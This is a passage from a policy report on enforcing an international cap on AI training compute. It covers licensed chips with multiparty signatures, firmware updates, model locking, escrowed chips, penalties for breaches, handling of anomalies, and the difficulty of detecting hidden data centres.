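A can't reuse a licence, because each one is valid only for the nonce it was issued for. Petrie calculates that even after 36 trillion licences, the chance of a new nonce matching an old one would be about 1 in 10²⁵. A also can't extract a signing key from the chip, because the chip holds only public keys.

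The chip runs only while it has a valid licence, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is hidden, shielded and offline. Without new licences, even such a chip eventually stops. Licences can arrive by any route, including on a storage device that someone carries into the building.

Chips already in use might support a simpler version with new firmware. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, a licence is a small file that names one chip, has its own serial number and permits a certain number of clock cycles. The paper's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last an H100 about six days at its maximum clock speed. The chip accepts only licences with a higher serial number than any it has already used.

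This version doesn't need a nonce, so the signatories can issue several licences in advance, but A could save them up and use them after the signatories had refused to issue more. To prevent this, the paper proposes requiring chips to prove they have used their old licences before they get new ones. According to the paper, an H100 may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of memory that an owner can't rewrite, so each licence might have to last a long time. The paper estimates that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, but says the firmware would probably be vulnerable to physical attack.

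A chip can slow down instead of stopping when its licence expires. Ansari describes a design from the research institute RAND in which the chip falls back to 1% of its normal performance. A could then still save its work and run small jobs. With all 20,000 chips at 1% of peak speed, A's hall would need about 16 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but 58 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the lowest limit in the treaty proposals.

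Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, cite Intel On Demand as a commercial precedent. It lets customers unlock extra features on Intel's data-centre processors, which shows that a chipmaker can sell hardware whose functions depend on a licence. But Intel's customers were paying for additional features and didn't have to fear that a rival government would take away the ones they had.

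### A 30-day allowance for 20,000 chips

Suppose A's chips can count FLOP reliably, and the signatories give each chip enough allowance for 30 days at 40% utilisation. That allowance is about 10²¹ FLOP per chip, or 2.1 × 10²⁵ for the hall. Four allowances would take A to 8.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a fifth would take it past a cap of 10²⁶.

The signatories couldn't simply refuse the fifth, because the allowance covers all of the hall's work, including answering customers' questions. They would have to know whether a single model had used most of the allowance. Petrie and Aarne suggest renewing licences only after auditors have received evidence that the chips followed the rules. A would then have to pass last month's checks to get next month's allowance.

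The unit of the allowance matters too. If the licence permitted 30 days' worth of clock cycles instead of a number of FLOP, A could raise its utilisation and do up to 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time. Two licences would then be enough to exceed the cap.

If the signatories refuse a renewal, A can still use whatever allowance its chips have left. In the worst case for B, A has just loaded a full one:

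| Length of allowance | Work still possible after a refusal, at 40% utilisation | Chip licences needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 80,000 |
| 30 days | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 240,000 |
| 7 days | 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1 million |
| 1 day | 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 7.3 million |

A 30-day allowance might be short enough for a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, but a cap of 10²⁴ would require daily licences. A day-long communications failure could then shut down the hall. Petrie suggests that licences last for days, so that engineers have time to restore a broken connection or find another.

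Petrie and Aarne would make frequent renewals easier with *data diodes*, devices that let data travel in only one direction. Licences could then enter the data centre without opening a path for A's secrets to leave. This doesn't work with Petrie's off-switches, because they have to send nonces out of the building. Each renewal would send out about 10 kilobytes per chip, or 200 megabytes for the hall. That is small compared with a large model's weights, but A would have trouble telling genuinely random nonces from an encrypted message.

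Restarts are another complication because a chip loses its unused allowance when it powers off, and the signatories can't prepare a new one in advance without knowing the next nonce. Judging by Meta's experience with Llama 3, a hall of this size would have about 11 interruptions a day. Any chip that lost power during one would sit idle until the signatories issued a new allowance. They would probably need an automatic signing service that ran day and night, which would make their keys easier to steal than if they were kept in a vault.

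### Three signatures out of five

If B alone signed A's licences, B could shut down A's hall at any time, and if A signed its own, it would face no limit. Under *k-of-n approval*, an action needs valid signatures from at least k of n named parties. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes this for training licences, with several "governors" sharing control.

Suppose the signatories are five states, A, B, C, D and E, and a licence needs signatures from any three of them. The chip counts at most one valid signature from each party on its list. In general, if a licence needs k of n signatures, any k parties can approve it and any n − k + 1 can block it. Both numbers are three here, so A needs the support of two of C, D and E to license its own chips over B's objection, and B needs the support of two of them to stop A's chips.

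One hostile state can't block or approve a request by itself. If E refuses to sign anything, A needs three signatures from the remaining four parties, including its own. If E signs anything A asks for, A still needs a signature from one more state. Someone who steals E's key can produce only one of the three signatures needed.

A silent signatory has the same effect as one that refuses. With two states silent, the other three must all agree. Ansari lists unresponsive signatories among the unsolved problems of multiparty control, which has no prototype. An agreement could treat silence as consent after a deadline, but then A could obtain consent by cutting a signatory's connection. Treating silence as refusal protects the cap better, but it puts A's data centre at greater risk.

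A state that loses its key permanently loses the ability to sign licences. After two losses, each of the remaining states has a veto, and after three, no chip can ever get another licence. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several countries and using signing devices that protect the key from theft. If every copy of a key is lost, Petrie's chips can't accept a new one because manufacturing fixes the public keys in the silicon, which also stops anyone from substituting their own key. The firmware version stores the public keys in firmware, so an update could replace a lost key, but a chipmaker acting on its government's orders could also use an update to replace a key that was not lost.

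To compare 3-of-5 with the alternatives, suppose each signatory is unreachable 5% of the time, independently of the others:

| Signatures needed | Who can stop A's chips | Who can license them over B's objection | Chance that too few signatories are reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 5 | all five together | A alone | almost 0 |
| Any 3 of 5 | any three | A and two others | 0.1% |
| All 5 | any one | nobody | 23% |

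The risk from theft, by contrast, falls as more signatures are required. If a thief had a 5% chance of stealing each key, the chance of getting enough keys to forge a licence would be 23% in a 1-of-5 system, 0.1% in a 3-of-5 system and almost zero if all five had to sign. A 3-of-5 system does well on both measures, but the calculation makes it look better than it is, because allies may refuse as a group and one cyberattack may prevent several governments from signing.

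*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion to Petrie and Aarne's report, suggests that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep chips running. All of those states would then have to agree before anyone's chips stopped, which would be a strong protection against abuse. The rule would suit stopping stolen chips or those of a dangerous third party. But if A were one of the licensing states, it could license itself, so the rule would not enforce a cap on A.

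The report predicts that major states would demand vetoes. Giving some states more votes than others could provide them. If A and B had two votes each, C, D and E had one each, and a licence needed six of the seven votes, both A and B would have to agree, along with any two of the others. A and B could then hold each other to the cap, and each could shut down the other's licensed chips. One possible benefit of this mutual veto, according to the report, is that a state that was falling behind could use it to negotiate a slowdown or a share of the technology.

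### Changing the rules on chips already in use

Engineers will need to update the firmware that enforces the licences, to repair flaws and to change the limits. Whoever controls the updates can remove the limits. Petrie and Aarne describe a "Guarantee Update Process" in which a device accepts new firmware only if k of n parties have signed its hash. A change to the whole system might need a larger majority than adjusting a number within an agreed range.

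An update can also change the list of parties who approve later updates. In a 3-of-5 system, three states could therefore remove the other two permanently. Three colluding states could do less harm with an operating licence, because the licence would expire.

A could also ignore an update it didn't like. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each licence state the oldest firmware version it will work with. A chip with older firmware would stop when its current licence ran out, so a 90-day licence would let A keep the old rules for up to 90 days.

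*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes that all approvers must sign a new set of rules, that the rules expire after a period such as three months, and that a majority can extend the current rules if negotiations fail. Unanimity protects each state from rules that the others design against it. The extension prevents one state from exploiting its veto. Without it, a state that had secretly disabled the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign any update and wait for everyone else's chips to lock.

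With only three approvers, however, two could make demands of the third by threatening to withhold the extension. Lowering the requirement to one signature would prevent this, but it would also let A agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for chips in a hidden data centre. Attestation would reveal old firmware on the chips that B knew about, but not on chips that A claimed to have lost. The report suggests keeping each state's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign conflicting rules, but leaves the details to future research.

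Chips could also revert to a permanent set of *baseline rules* when their current rules expired. These might always allow any computation on a small, isolated cluster, and the use of models that the approvers had already judged safe. An expired agreement would then do less damage. But the approvers couldn't repair a flaw in the baseline without the users' help, and Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that it is hard to choose how much the baseline should allow. The limits would achieve little if it allowed too much, but it would hardly protect anyone from the effects of an expired agreement if it allowed too little.

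Another safeguard is a *ratchet*, which lets the rules become looser but never stricter, so A would know that B could not tighten the limits later. It suits an agreement that starts with severe restrictions and relaxes them, but not one whose compute cap has to fall as algorithms improve.

### Keeping a trained model locked

*Model locking* controls the result of a training run. In the version Al Ramiah and colleagues describe, a secure processor encrypts a model's weights before they leave the chip. The developer can train and test the model on approved chips, but can't run it elsewhere or publish it in usable form until an oversight body releases the decryption key.

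The oversight body could be a group of states, each with a share of the key. A standard way to divide a key, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides it in an equation. For a 3-of-5 system, the equation is

s(x) = K + ax + bx²

K is the key, and a and b are random numbers that nobody keeps. The five states receive s(1) to s(5). If K is 7, a is 2 and b is 1, their shares are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Any three states can work out the equation and recover K. The first three, for example, can calculate 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which two states together learn nothing about the key from their shares.

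Using or blocking a 3-of-5 decryption key takes as many states as approving or blocking a 3-of-5 licence, but mistakes are harder to undo. If three states lose their shares, the locked model may be permanently unusable. If three collude to unlock it, they don't have to wait for a licence request from a chip, and the others may never find out. A licence granted by mistake expires, but unlocked weights can't be recalled once someone has copied them.

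Locking a model doesn't limit how much compute goes into it. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that it doesn't stop a developer from misusing a model internally, on chips that can already run it. Locking could support a compute cap if the states released the key only when the model's compute record showed that it stayed below the limit. A state that trained a model over the limit could not sell it widely, though it could still use it in its own approved data centres. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that the technology needs one to five years of research.

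### The dispute over kill switches

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In a notice translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator said that, according to American AI experts, Nvidia's chip-tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature. The state news agency Xinhua reported in *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) that the summons was meant to protect Chinese users' cybersecurity and data.

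Ten days earlier, China's Ministry of State Security had warned that manufacturers might be able to control some foreign chips remotely. Within two weeks of the summons, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Beijing had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work.

Nvidia denied the allegation. In the week after the summons, its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He argued that a kill switch would help hackers, create a single point of failure and be a permanent flaw that the user can't control. He cited the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip from the US National Security Agency. The government could obtain the chip's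 keys through an escrow system, and researchers found basic flaws in the design.

A treaty could partly meet both objections. China objected to secret control by a foreign company or government. Under an agreement, it would know about the off-switch, help to audit it and hold one of the keys. Nvidia's warning about a single point of failure applies less to a system that needs several states' signatures, but a flaw common to every chip could still let an attacker disable them all or run them all without a licence. To address this, Petrie proposes putting several different kinds of security block on each chip.

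Nvidia's opposition doesn't determine what is technically possible. In November 2026, US Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia's staff had privately told him that the company could implement the chip-tracking measures in a bill before Congress, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's industry association had called those measures "potentially infeasible". However, the measures concern a chip's location, and their feasibility doesn't prove that a secure off-switch would work.

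### Shut-offs as a weapon, and by accident

In a crisis, B and its allies could withhold A's licences to damage its economy. Ansari regards this as the main objection to remote disablement, because many states would refuse to give anyone such power over them. The usual answer is to share the power among several countries, but Ansari notes that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail. Longer licences would also protect A, but they would let it do more computing after a justified refusal.

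Licences could even make an agreement less stable. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* uses a simple model in which two states keep to an agreement as long as

v × (1 − c) × w < 1

v is the value of winning an AI race compared with keeping the agreement, c is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe for both, and w is the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins. If v is 1.5 and c is 10%, neither state gains by cheating unless w is above 74%. If v is 2, the threshold falls to 56%.

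When an agreement relies only on verification, B can respond to cheating at once by using its own chips freely. If B's chips need licences, A could find a way around the controls, start a forbidden run and then refuse to sign B's licences, which would raise w. Verification alone therefore seems likely to be more stable, unless a state could gain a decisive advantage within hours of breaking the rules. The values of v and c are guesses, but the argument is a good reason not to add off-switches to a treaty until both sides are confident that neither can disable the ones on its own chips.

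Governments could also misuse licences at home, for example by denying them to companies that criticised the government. The report proposes applying the controls only to specialised AI chips, not to personal devices. Baseline rules would protect small users, and countries could write further protections into law.

A faulty security block could stop a chip with a valid licence even if nobody intended harm, and Nvidia points out that its chips are in medical scanners and air-traffic systems. Testing could reduce faults, and slowing a chip to 1% of its performance would be less abrupt than stopping it, though that might not be enough for a busy hospital system. It would be better to leave such equipment out of the scheme. The report suggests that the veto might cover only chips used for AI research and development, if designers can reliably prevent other chips from doing that work.

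The signature method is a longer-term risk. Petrie's main design uses ECDSA, a common method that a large quantum computer could break, and engineers can't replace circuits in finished chips. An attacker who broke the method could forge unlimited licences. Petrie would therefore include some blocks with quantum-resistant signatures, some with secret keys that the signatories also hold, and some that use no cryptography.

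A block without cryptography would store 10,000 secret bits, and each licence would have to reveal 50 that the block had selected at random. After 100 monthly licences, an eavesdropper might know half of the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the 50 in the next request. Petrie estimates that this would take about a year at one guess a second. If the eavesdropper could get a new request after each wrong guess, the average time would fall to about three weeks, because some requests would by chance be mostly for known bits. To counter this, the block would need to request more bits for each licence and store more in total.

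## Holding assets in escrow and responding to a breach

If State A's chips run without licences, or A has found a way around the licences, State B can't stop a forbidden run. It can only try to make A lose more from the run than it gains. B and other states could penalise A after a breach, for example by restricting trade. A could also give a third party something valuable in advance, which the third party would keep if A broke the agreement.

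### How large the loss has to be

Cankaya's condition for deterrence, with p as the chance of detection, L as the loss and G as the gain, applies if A keeps its gain even after B finds out:

pL > G

Detection may instead cancel the gain, for example because A has to delete the model. A then gains G only when B misses the breach, so cheating is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average, and the condition is

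pL > (1 − p)G

With a detection probability of 0.5, the loss has to be more than twice the gain if A keeps the gain after detection, but only more than the gain if detection cancels it.

| Chance of detection | Loss needed if A keeps the gain | Loss needed if detection cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 × G | 0.1 × G |
| 50% | 2 × G | 1 × G |
| 40% | 2.5 × G | 1.5 × G |
| 10% | 10 × G | 9 × G |

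Cancelling the gain always lowers the necessary loss by G, which is most of that loss when B detects 90% of breaches but only a small part of it when B detects 10%.

Whether B can cancel A's gain depends largely on how soon B discovers the breach. A's hall would take about 145 days to pass a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. If B noticed on day 150 and A deleted the model, A would have gained little that it couldn't have gained legally. But once A has finished a much larger run, it can hide a copy of the weights, and B can't take away what A's engineers have learned. It is safer for B to assume that A will keep the gain.

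### States that cheat only in secret

The two conditions correspond to two versions of the covert-adversary model that Cankaya borrows from cryptography. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) studied parties that want to compute something together without revealing their data to each other. Earlier protocols protected either against parties that follow the rules but try to learn the others' data, or against parties that will cheat in any way they can. The first kind of protection was often too weak and the second too slow.

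Aumann and Lindell therefore introduced the covert adversary, which cheats only in secret, as a middle case. They thought it described many people in business, politics and diplomacy. In one version of their model, a cheat keeps the stolen data even if the others catch it, which they compare to letting bank robbers keep the money after an arrest. In a stricter version, a cheat that is caught gets nothing.

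B's checks don't have to be perfect against a covert adversary. Cankaya points out that such an adversary has to stay hidden every time, while an openly hostile state can attack as often as it likes. If a forbidden run required ten separate deceptions, each with a 20% chance of discovery, B would have an 89% chance of noticing at least one.

The model fails if A no longer cares about secrecy, for example because it has decided to leave the agreement openly. It also fails if A has enough to gain from cheating. Aumann and Lindell acknowledge that a party may weigh the risk of discovery against the benefits of cheating, and may accept that risk.

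### Chips held in another country

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could reassure its rivals if it developed far more powerful AI than they had. They worry that a rival, fearing for its survival, might start a war to prevent this. One of their more speculative ideas is for the United States to place assets in escrow with a third party and get them back only if it kept its promise not to use AI to threaten other countries' survival.

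AI chips are a promising asset to hold in escrow because their owner can use them remotely. The United States could keep many chips in a jurisdiction it had little control over and still train and run models on them over a network. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to agree to anything like this today.

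They also analyse the escrow as a game between two states. In the basic version, an aggressive state would be as willing to pay the deposit as a peaceful one, since both want to avoid a war, so B can't infer A's intentions from the payment. The deposit works only by making a breach unprofitable, so it must be worth at least as much as the gain from the breach. They assume that a state that breaks its promise always loses the deposit. If B detected only half of all breaches, the deposit would have to be worth twice the gain.

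Detection is a bigger problem for a compute cap than for the promise Patell and Guest discuss. An attack on another country is hard to miss, but a forbidden training run may leave no visible sign, so the escrow would depend on meters and audits to detect it. A cap suits escrow better in other ways. Exceeding it might put A a few months ahead, which is worth less than lasting dominance over its rivals. A and B could both pay deposits, so neither would make a one-sided concession. The host could also meter the chips in its own territory, which would leave fewer for B to monitor inside A.

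If the agreement set a date for returning A's chips, A could wait until then and cheat the next day. Patell and Guest therefore propose leaving the chips in escrow indefinitely, which is tolerable only because A can still use them. This also helps with another problem they raise, that a government's intentions can change with its leaders or as the prize gets closer. When old chips needed replacing, A could send the new ones before the host released the old ones. If the agreement ended, the host would have to keep the deposit until B had finished checking the last records. Otherwise, A could cheat in the final months and get its chips back before B found out.

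They also suggest returning the assets a fixed time after AI reaches a certain level, which would give rivals time to negotiate or catch up. That suits a temporary cap better than a permanent one.

**Size of the escrow.** Suppose A has ten halls with 200,000 chips and moves 50,000 of them abroad into escrow. At about $30,000 each, the price implied by Baker and colleagues' estimate of replacement costs, the escrowed chips are worth $1.5 billion. If the probability of detecting a breach is 0.5, A's expected loss is $750 million, which would outweigh any smaller gain from the breach, even if A kept that gain after being caught. A government that expected AI to determine its economic and military future would value the gain far more highly.

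Patell and Guest see no easy way to decide how large the deposit should be. A deposit large enough to deter an aggressive state may be more than any government would agree to, and powerful AI could make its owner so rich that today's large sums would seem trivial. They suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI can't make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. Chips, by contrast, lose value with each new generation.

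A state with powerful enough AI might recover its deposit by force. The host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack, so the state would have to strike the host and its own rival at the same time. This is less of a worry under a compute cap, since a state that has just finished a forbidden run may not yet have any new weapons. More subtly, the state could pressure the host to ignore a breach. It could also copy its models home before cheating, so that it risked only the hardware.

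A has reason to fear the host too. Harack and colleagues compare such a site to an embassy, which its own state guards but the host can always take by force. If the host could keep any chips that A forfeited, it would also profit from finding A guilty. Destroying the forfeited chips or leaving them switched off would remove that incentive.

### A shared data centre in a neutral country

Harack and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for housing the computers that check samples of A's work. A neutral state or an international institution would hold the data centre. A and B would both inspect and monitor it, and normally nothing could enter or leave unless both agreed. The two states could also use such sites for large-scale training. A state with chips there could not keep all of its computing power if it left the agreement.

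In this proposal, a state would incur the loss by leaving the agreement, whereas Patell and Guest's host would impose it for a breach. A state that cheated in secret at home and stayed in the agreement would lose nothing unless the two sides added a forfeiture rule. But auditors could also use the shared site to check models without moving them out of the building, and a few large sites would be cheaper to monitor than many small ones. These benefits make the site easier to justify than a deposit whose only purpose is to be at risk.

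Joint control has a drawback at this scale. Harack and colleagues suggest that each state might reserve the right to wipe or destroy every device with memory at a verification site, to keep an attacker from stealing secrets. At a site with a quarter of A's chips, the same right would let B destroy a large part of A's computing power without proving that A had breached the agreement.

### Penalties that need no deposit

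If A buys its chips from B's companies, B can stop the sales. According to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Chinese companies have reportedly ordered more than 2 million of Nvidia's H200 chips, a hundred times as many as A's hall holds. The threat works only while A can't make enough good chips itself, and it doesn't affect the chips A already has.

B also can't threaten to withhold chips that it wouldn't have sold anyway. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, says US technology controls could move toward either a transactional approach to China or robust enforcement, but that a middle path is more likely. Under a transactional approach, the United States would have more sales it could threaten to stop, but China would also have more chips it could use to cheat.

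B could instead match A's breach with a run of its own. Suppose both states have models just under the cap, and A secretly trains its model for another 145 days. If B found out only at the end, it would need 145 days in a hall of the same size to catch up. If it found out after 30 days and started at once, A would be only 30 days ahead. Matching therefore depends on quick checks, but Harack and colleagues expect the two sides to disagree about how quick they should be. The verifier wants short delays, while the prover may prefer longer ones to ease its security concerns. Matching also gives up the limit the agreement was meant to protect, so B might do better to match only the size of the breach and keep the rest of the agreement.

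Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a broader threat in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. They argue that China will not accept a deal to pace AI development that would keep it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to encourage a deal that binds both countries. They intend the threat to secure an agreement, but it could also help enforce one, as long as the United States left trade alone while China complied.

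Restricting trade would also hurt B's own companies, so A may doubt that B would do it. If A thinks there is only a 50% chance that B would, the threatened loss has to be twice as large to have the same effect as a certain one. The threat of losing assets in escrow is more credible because the third party already holds them.

The damage to A's reputation would probably not be enough. Patell and Guest doubt that voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to a rival, especially if the country benefited. Other governments could punish A only if they still had some influence over it after it gained its advantage. The most powerful states are also the hardest to punish. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China, which could put heavy pressure on a smaller member but much less on either of the two leading countries.

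### From an anomaly to an inspection

None of these penalties should follow directly from an alarm. Suppose B checks 300 randomly chosen intervals of A's work each month. In June, A's data match the hashes for all 300, but re-running the work gives a different result for three of them. The cause could be cheating or a technical fault.

The auditors would first repeat the three re-runs on other machines and check that A had recorded the right settings. They would also compare the three mismatches with the error rate from earlier tests of the system. If honest work had failed once in every 1,000 checks in those tests, the chance of three or more failures in a month would be about 1 in 280, which is low enough to justify further questions. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly forceful steps.

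**Clarification.** B first asks A to explain. Baker and colleagues cite arms control research that recommends a permanent commission of experts from both sides to deal promptly with ambiguities and technical violations. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose regular talks modelled on an existing arrangement between the U.S. and Chinese militaries for incidents at sea. The two countries might be able to build on these talks. Godek and Elmgren argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find them useful, and they recommend having them in place before a crisis.

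**Focused investigation.** If A replies that a faulty software update affected 200 servers, B can check many more intervals from those servers, interview their operators, or assign more analysts and satellites to the site. When the International Atomic Energy Agency has doubts about a nuclear facility, it often has the whole inventory of material measured again, which is slow and expensive. The equivalent here would be recounting every chip in the hall. Baker and colleagues see some value in the expense because it gives A a reason to keep careful records.

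**Wider disclosure.** A could agree to let the tests in the auditing room reveal more than whether its work complied. A few kilobytes of test results might settle the question, but releasing them would pose some risk to A's algorithms and training data. The two states could also let people examine A's declarations directly, starting with A's own employees who know the work. As a last resort, B's inspectors might read A's code, which would give up some of the confidentiality the system was designed to protect.

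Harack and colleagues describe a compromise in which human assessors work inside a neutral data centre, see only what A has agreed to show them, and send out only a yes or no on each question. The assessors' memories can't be wiped afterwards as a computer's can, so they might have to accept a ban on working for any state or major AI company for several years. For an extreme case, Harack and colleagues consider having the assessors live in isolation for years, but think this would be unworkable in most situations.

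If B suspects a dangerous run is under way, it could demand that A switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. A 30-day pause would cost A's hall about $29 million in computing time at $2 per chip-hour, a price that Baker and colleagues use for an H100. The pause would show that no violation was continuing on the switched-off chips, but it would not rule out one on chips that A had never declared.

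### From a finding to a penalty

Harack and colleagues observe that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable, so A and B have to decide how much certainty they need. Even if the checks are good, most alarms may be false. As an invented example, suppose there is a 5% chance that A is cheating in a given year, and B's checks detect cheating 90% of the time but wrongly accuse an honest A 10% of the time. After one alarm, the chance that A is cheating is only 32%. It rises to 81% if a second, independent check with the same error rates also raises an alarm, and to 97% after a third.

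This assumes the checks are independent. If all three rely on the same faulty software, the second and third add nothing. An agreement could reasonably allow an investigation after one alarm and a pause after two independent ones. It could require stronger evidence before anyone destroyed A's chips.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because they make honesty less rewarding. If an honest A has a chance f of suffering the same penalty by mistake, the condition for deterrence when A keeps its gain becomes

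(p − f)L > G

If p is 0.5 and f is 0.1, the loss has to be more than 2.5 times the gain, rather than more than twice the gain. An honest A would then expect to lose a quarter of G to mistaken penalties, and might prefer not to join. B therefore can't make up for poor evidence simply by threatening harsher penalties.

Mistakes can have worse consequences than a lost deposit. Cankaya cites the overconfident claims that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence. B might also raise a false alarm on purpose, to get A's chips switched off. Patell and Guest point out that the larger the penalty, the more assurance a state will want that its rival can't fake the evidence that triggers it.

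Someone has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. If both A and B had to agree, A could block any finding against it, and if B could decide alone, A would never hand over a deposit. Patell and Guest describe a precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. A participant could notify the UN Security Council of a serious violation, and UN sanctions then returned automatically unless the Council voted within a set period to continue sanctions relief.

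In an escrow, the host could similarly keep A's chips after a formal complaint unless a majority of other states voted to release them. A couldn't delay the penalty by prolonging the argument, but a false accusation would also trigger it if the other states couldn't agree. Patell and Guest are unsure whether such a vote is desirable. A powerful state might use it to escape punishment, but without it, nobody could correct a disastrous mistake.

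A temporary penalty would do less harm if it were imposed by mistake. The host could cut off A's access to a tenth of the chips for a month, restore it if A turned out to be innocent, and destroy chips only after a final finding. Suspending access would deter less than destroying the chips, but B could justify it on weaker evidence.

### Excuses that B can't disprove

State A can avoid a penalty by creating enough doubt, even if it convinces no one that it is innocent. If this works half the time, a detection probability of 0.5 has the same effect as one of 0.25, and the loss needed to deter A rises from twice the gain to four times the gain. Cankaya says the two states need a procedure that reliably ends by attributing an anomaly to either technical error or malice, but doesn't say what procedure would satisfy both.

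Adding up anomalies over time would help B distinguish cheating from malfunctions. Under the error rate in the example, B would expect three or four accidental mismatches in a year of monthly checks. If A cheated in a way that caused two every month, it could explain each one as a malfunction, but 24 in a year would be very hard to explain. B would also need to be patient after a single bad month, because even if A were honest, there would be a 35% chance of at least one month with three or more mismatches over ten years.

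Baker and colleagues suggest imposing part of a penalty, or all of it with some probability, when the evidence is ambiguous. This is meant to stop A from splitting a large violation into many small ones, each too doubtful to punish. If B had 30% confidence in each of ten suspected violations and imposed 30% of the penalty each time, A would incur the equivalent of three full penalties, rather than none if B insisted on near-certainty.

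Partial penalties should start small because they would also fall on an honest state with unreliable equipment. A and B could agree on a yearly allowance for errors and count any unexplained work beyond it towards A's compute cap, whatever the cause. B would then not have to prove what A intended. The same rule could apply if A blamed a company for acting without the government's knowledge, since A's government is much better placed than B to control that company.

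## Chips and training methods that the meters miss

State B's meters can't count work on chips that State A never declared. Even if every chip had a meter, developers might learn to build dangerous systems with less training compute than the cap allows.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a verifier must ensure that monitored chips are not used to break the rules, ensure that newly made chips go into monitored facilities, and find existing chips outside those facilities. Meters and licences help only with the first task, and the eight proposals they compared also concentrate on it. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks.

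### How small a site can hide

The figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a database of who owns the world's AI computing power. The figure appears to be in H100-equivalents, which measure a chip's peak speed relative to an H100's, usually with 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *Changelog* for April 2026 treats one million H100-equivalents as about 5% of the total, which implies a total of about 20 million.

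Epoch had located only 15% of these chips, about 3 million, in identified facilities. It could name the owners of 15.7 million. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.1 million to China, and the rest belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for.

The 15% figure makes the search look harder than it is, because Epoch AI catalogued large sites from public sources, and intelligence agencies may be able to find many more. But the stock of chips is growing quickly. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that Nvidia alone would produce 23 million H100-equivalents that year, so the world total has probably more than doubled since the count.

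Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. The cooling equipment makes these sites recognisable. A site that size may have rows of cooling towers beside a building of only 2,000 square metres, whereas just 3% of US commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have even one. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

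The 10-megawatt figure rests on one open study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program found every test site above 10 megawatts and missed four smaller ones, which is a good result, but nobody was hiding those sites. Koopmanschap and Barten say that B can't rule out an actively concealed site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger size would be difficult to hide. Electricity records might help, but a state can generate its own power, and smelters and paper mills also use large, steady amounts of electricity, as a data centre does.

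At 40% utilisation, hidden sites would reach the proposed limits in these times:

| H100s at the site | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 100 | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years | centuries |

If no training run lasts longer than a year, satellites can support a ban on runs above about 10²⁶ FLOP, but only if A isn't disguising its sites. If A can hide 100,000 chips, even a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP is unsafe. With a single container of chips, A could violate the 10²⁴ FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose, so B would have to know where almost every chip had gone.

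Newer chips make this worse because they perform more operations for the same amount of heat, and satellite images show a site's cooling equipment, not the number of operations it runs. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia claims that its Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell, the generation after the H100. If that held for training, a 10-megawatt site could match more than 50,000 H100s and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in less than two months.

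B can also look for people who know about a secret data centre, such as its cooling technicians, hardware vendors and operators. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing such people and comparing their accounts with A's declarations. This works better for large sites, since a small one employs fewer people who might talk.

### Following chips from the factory

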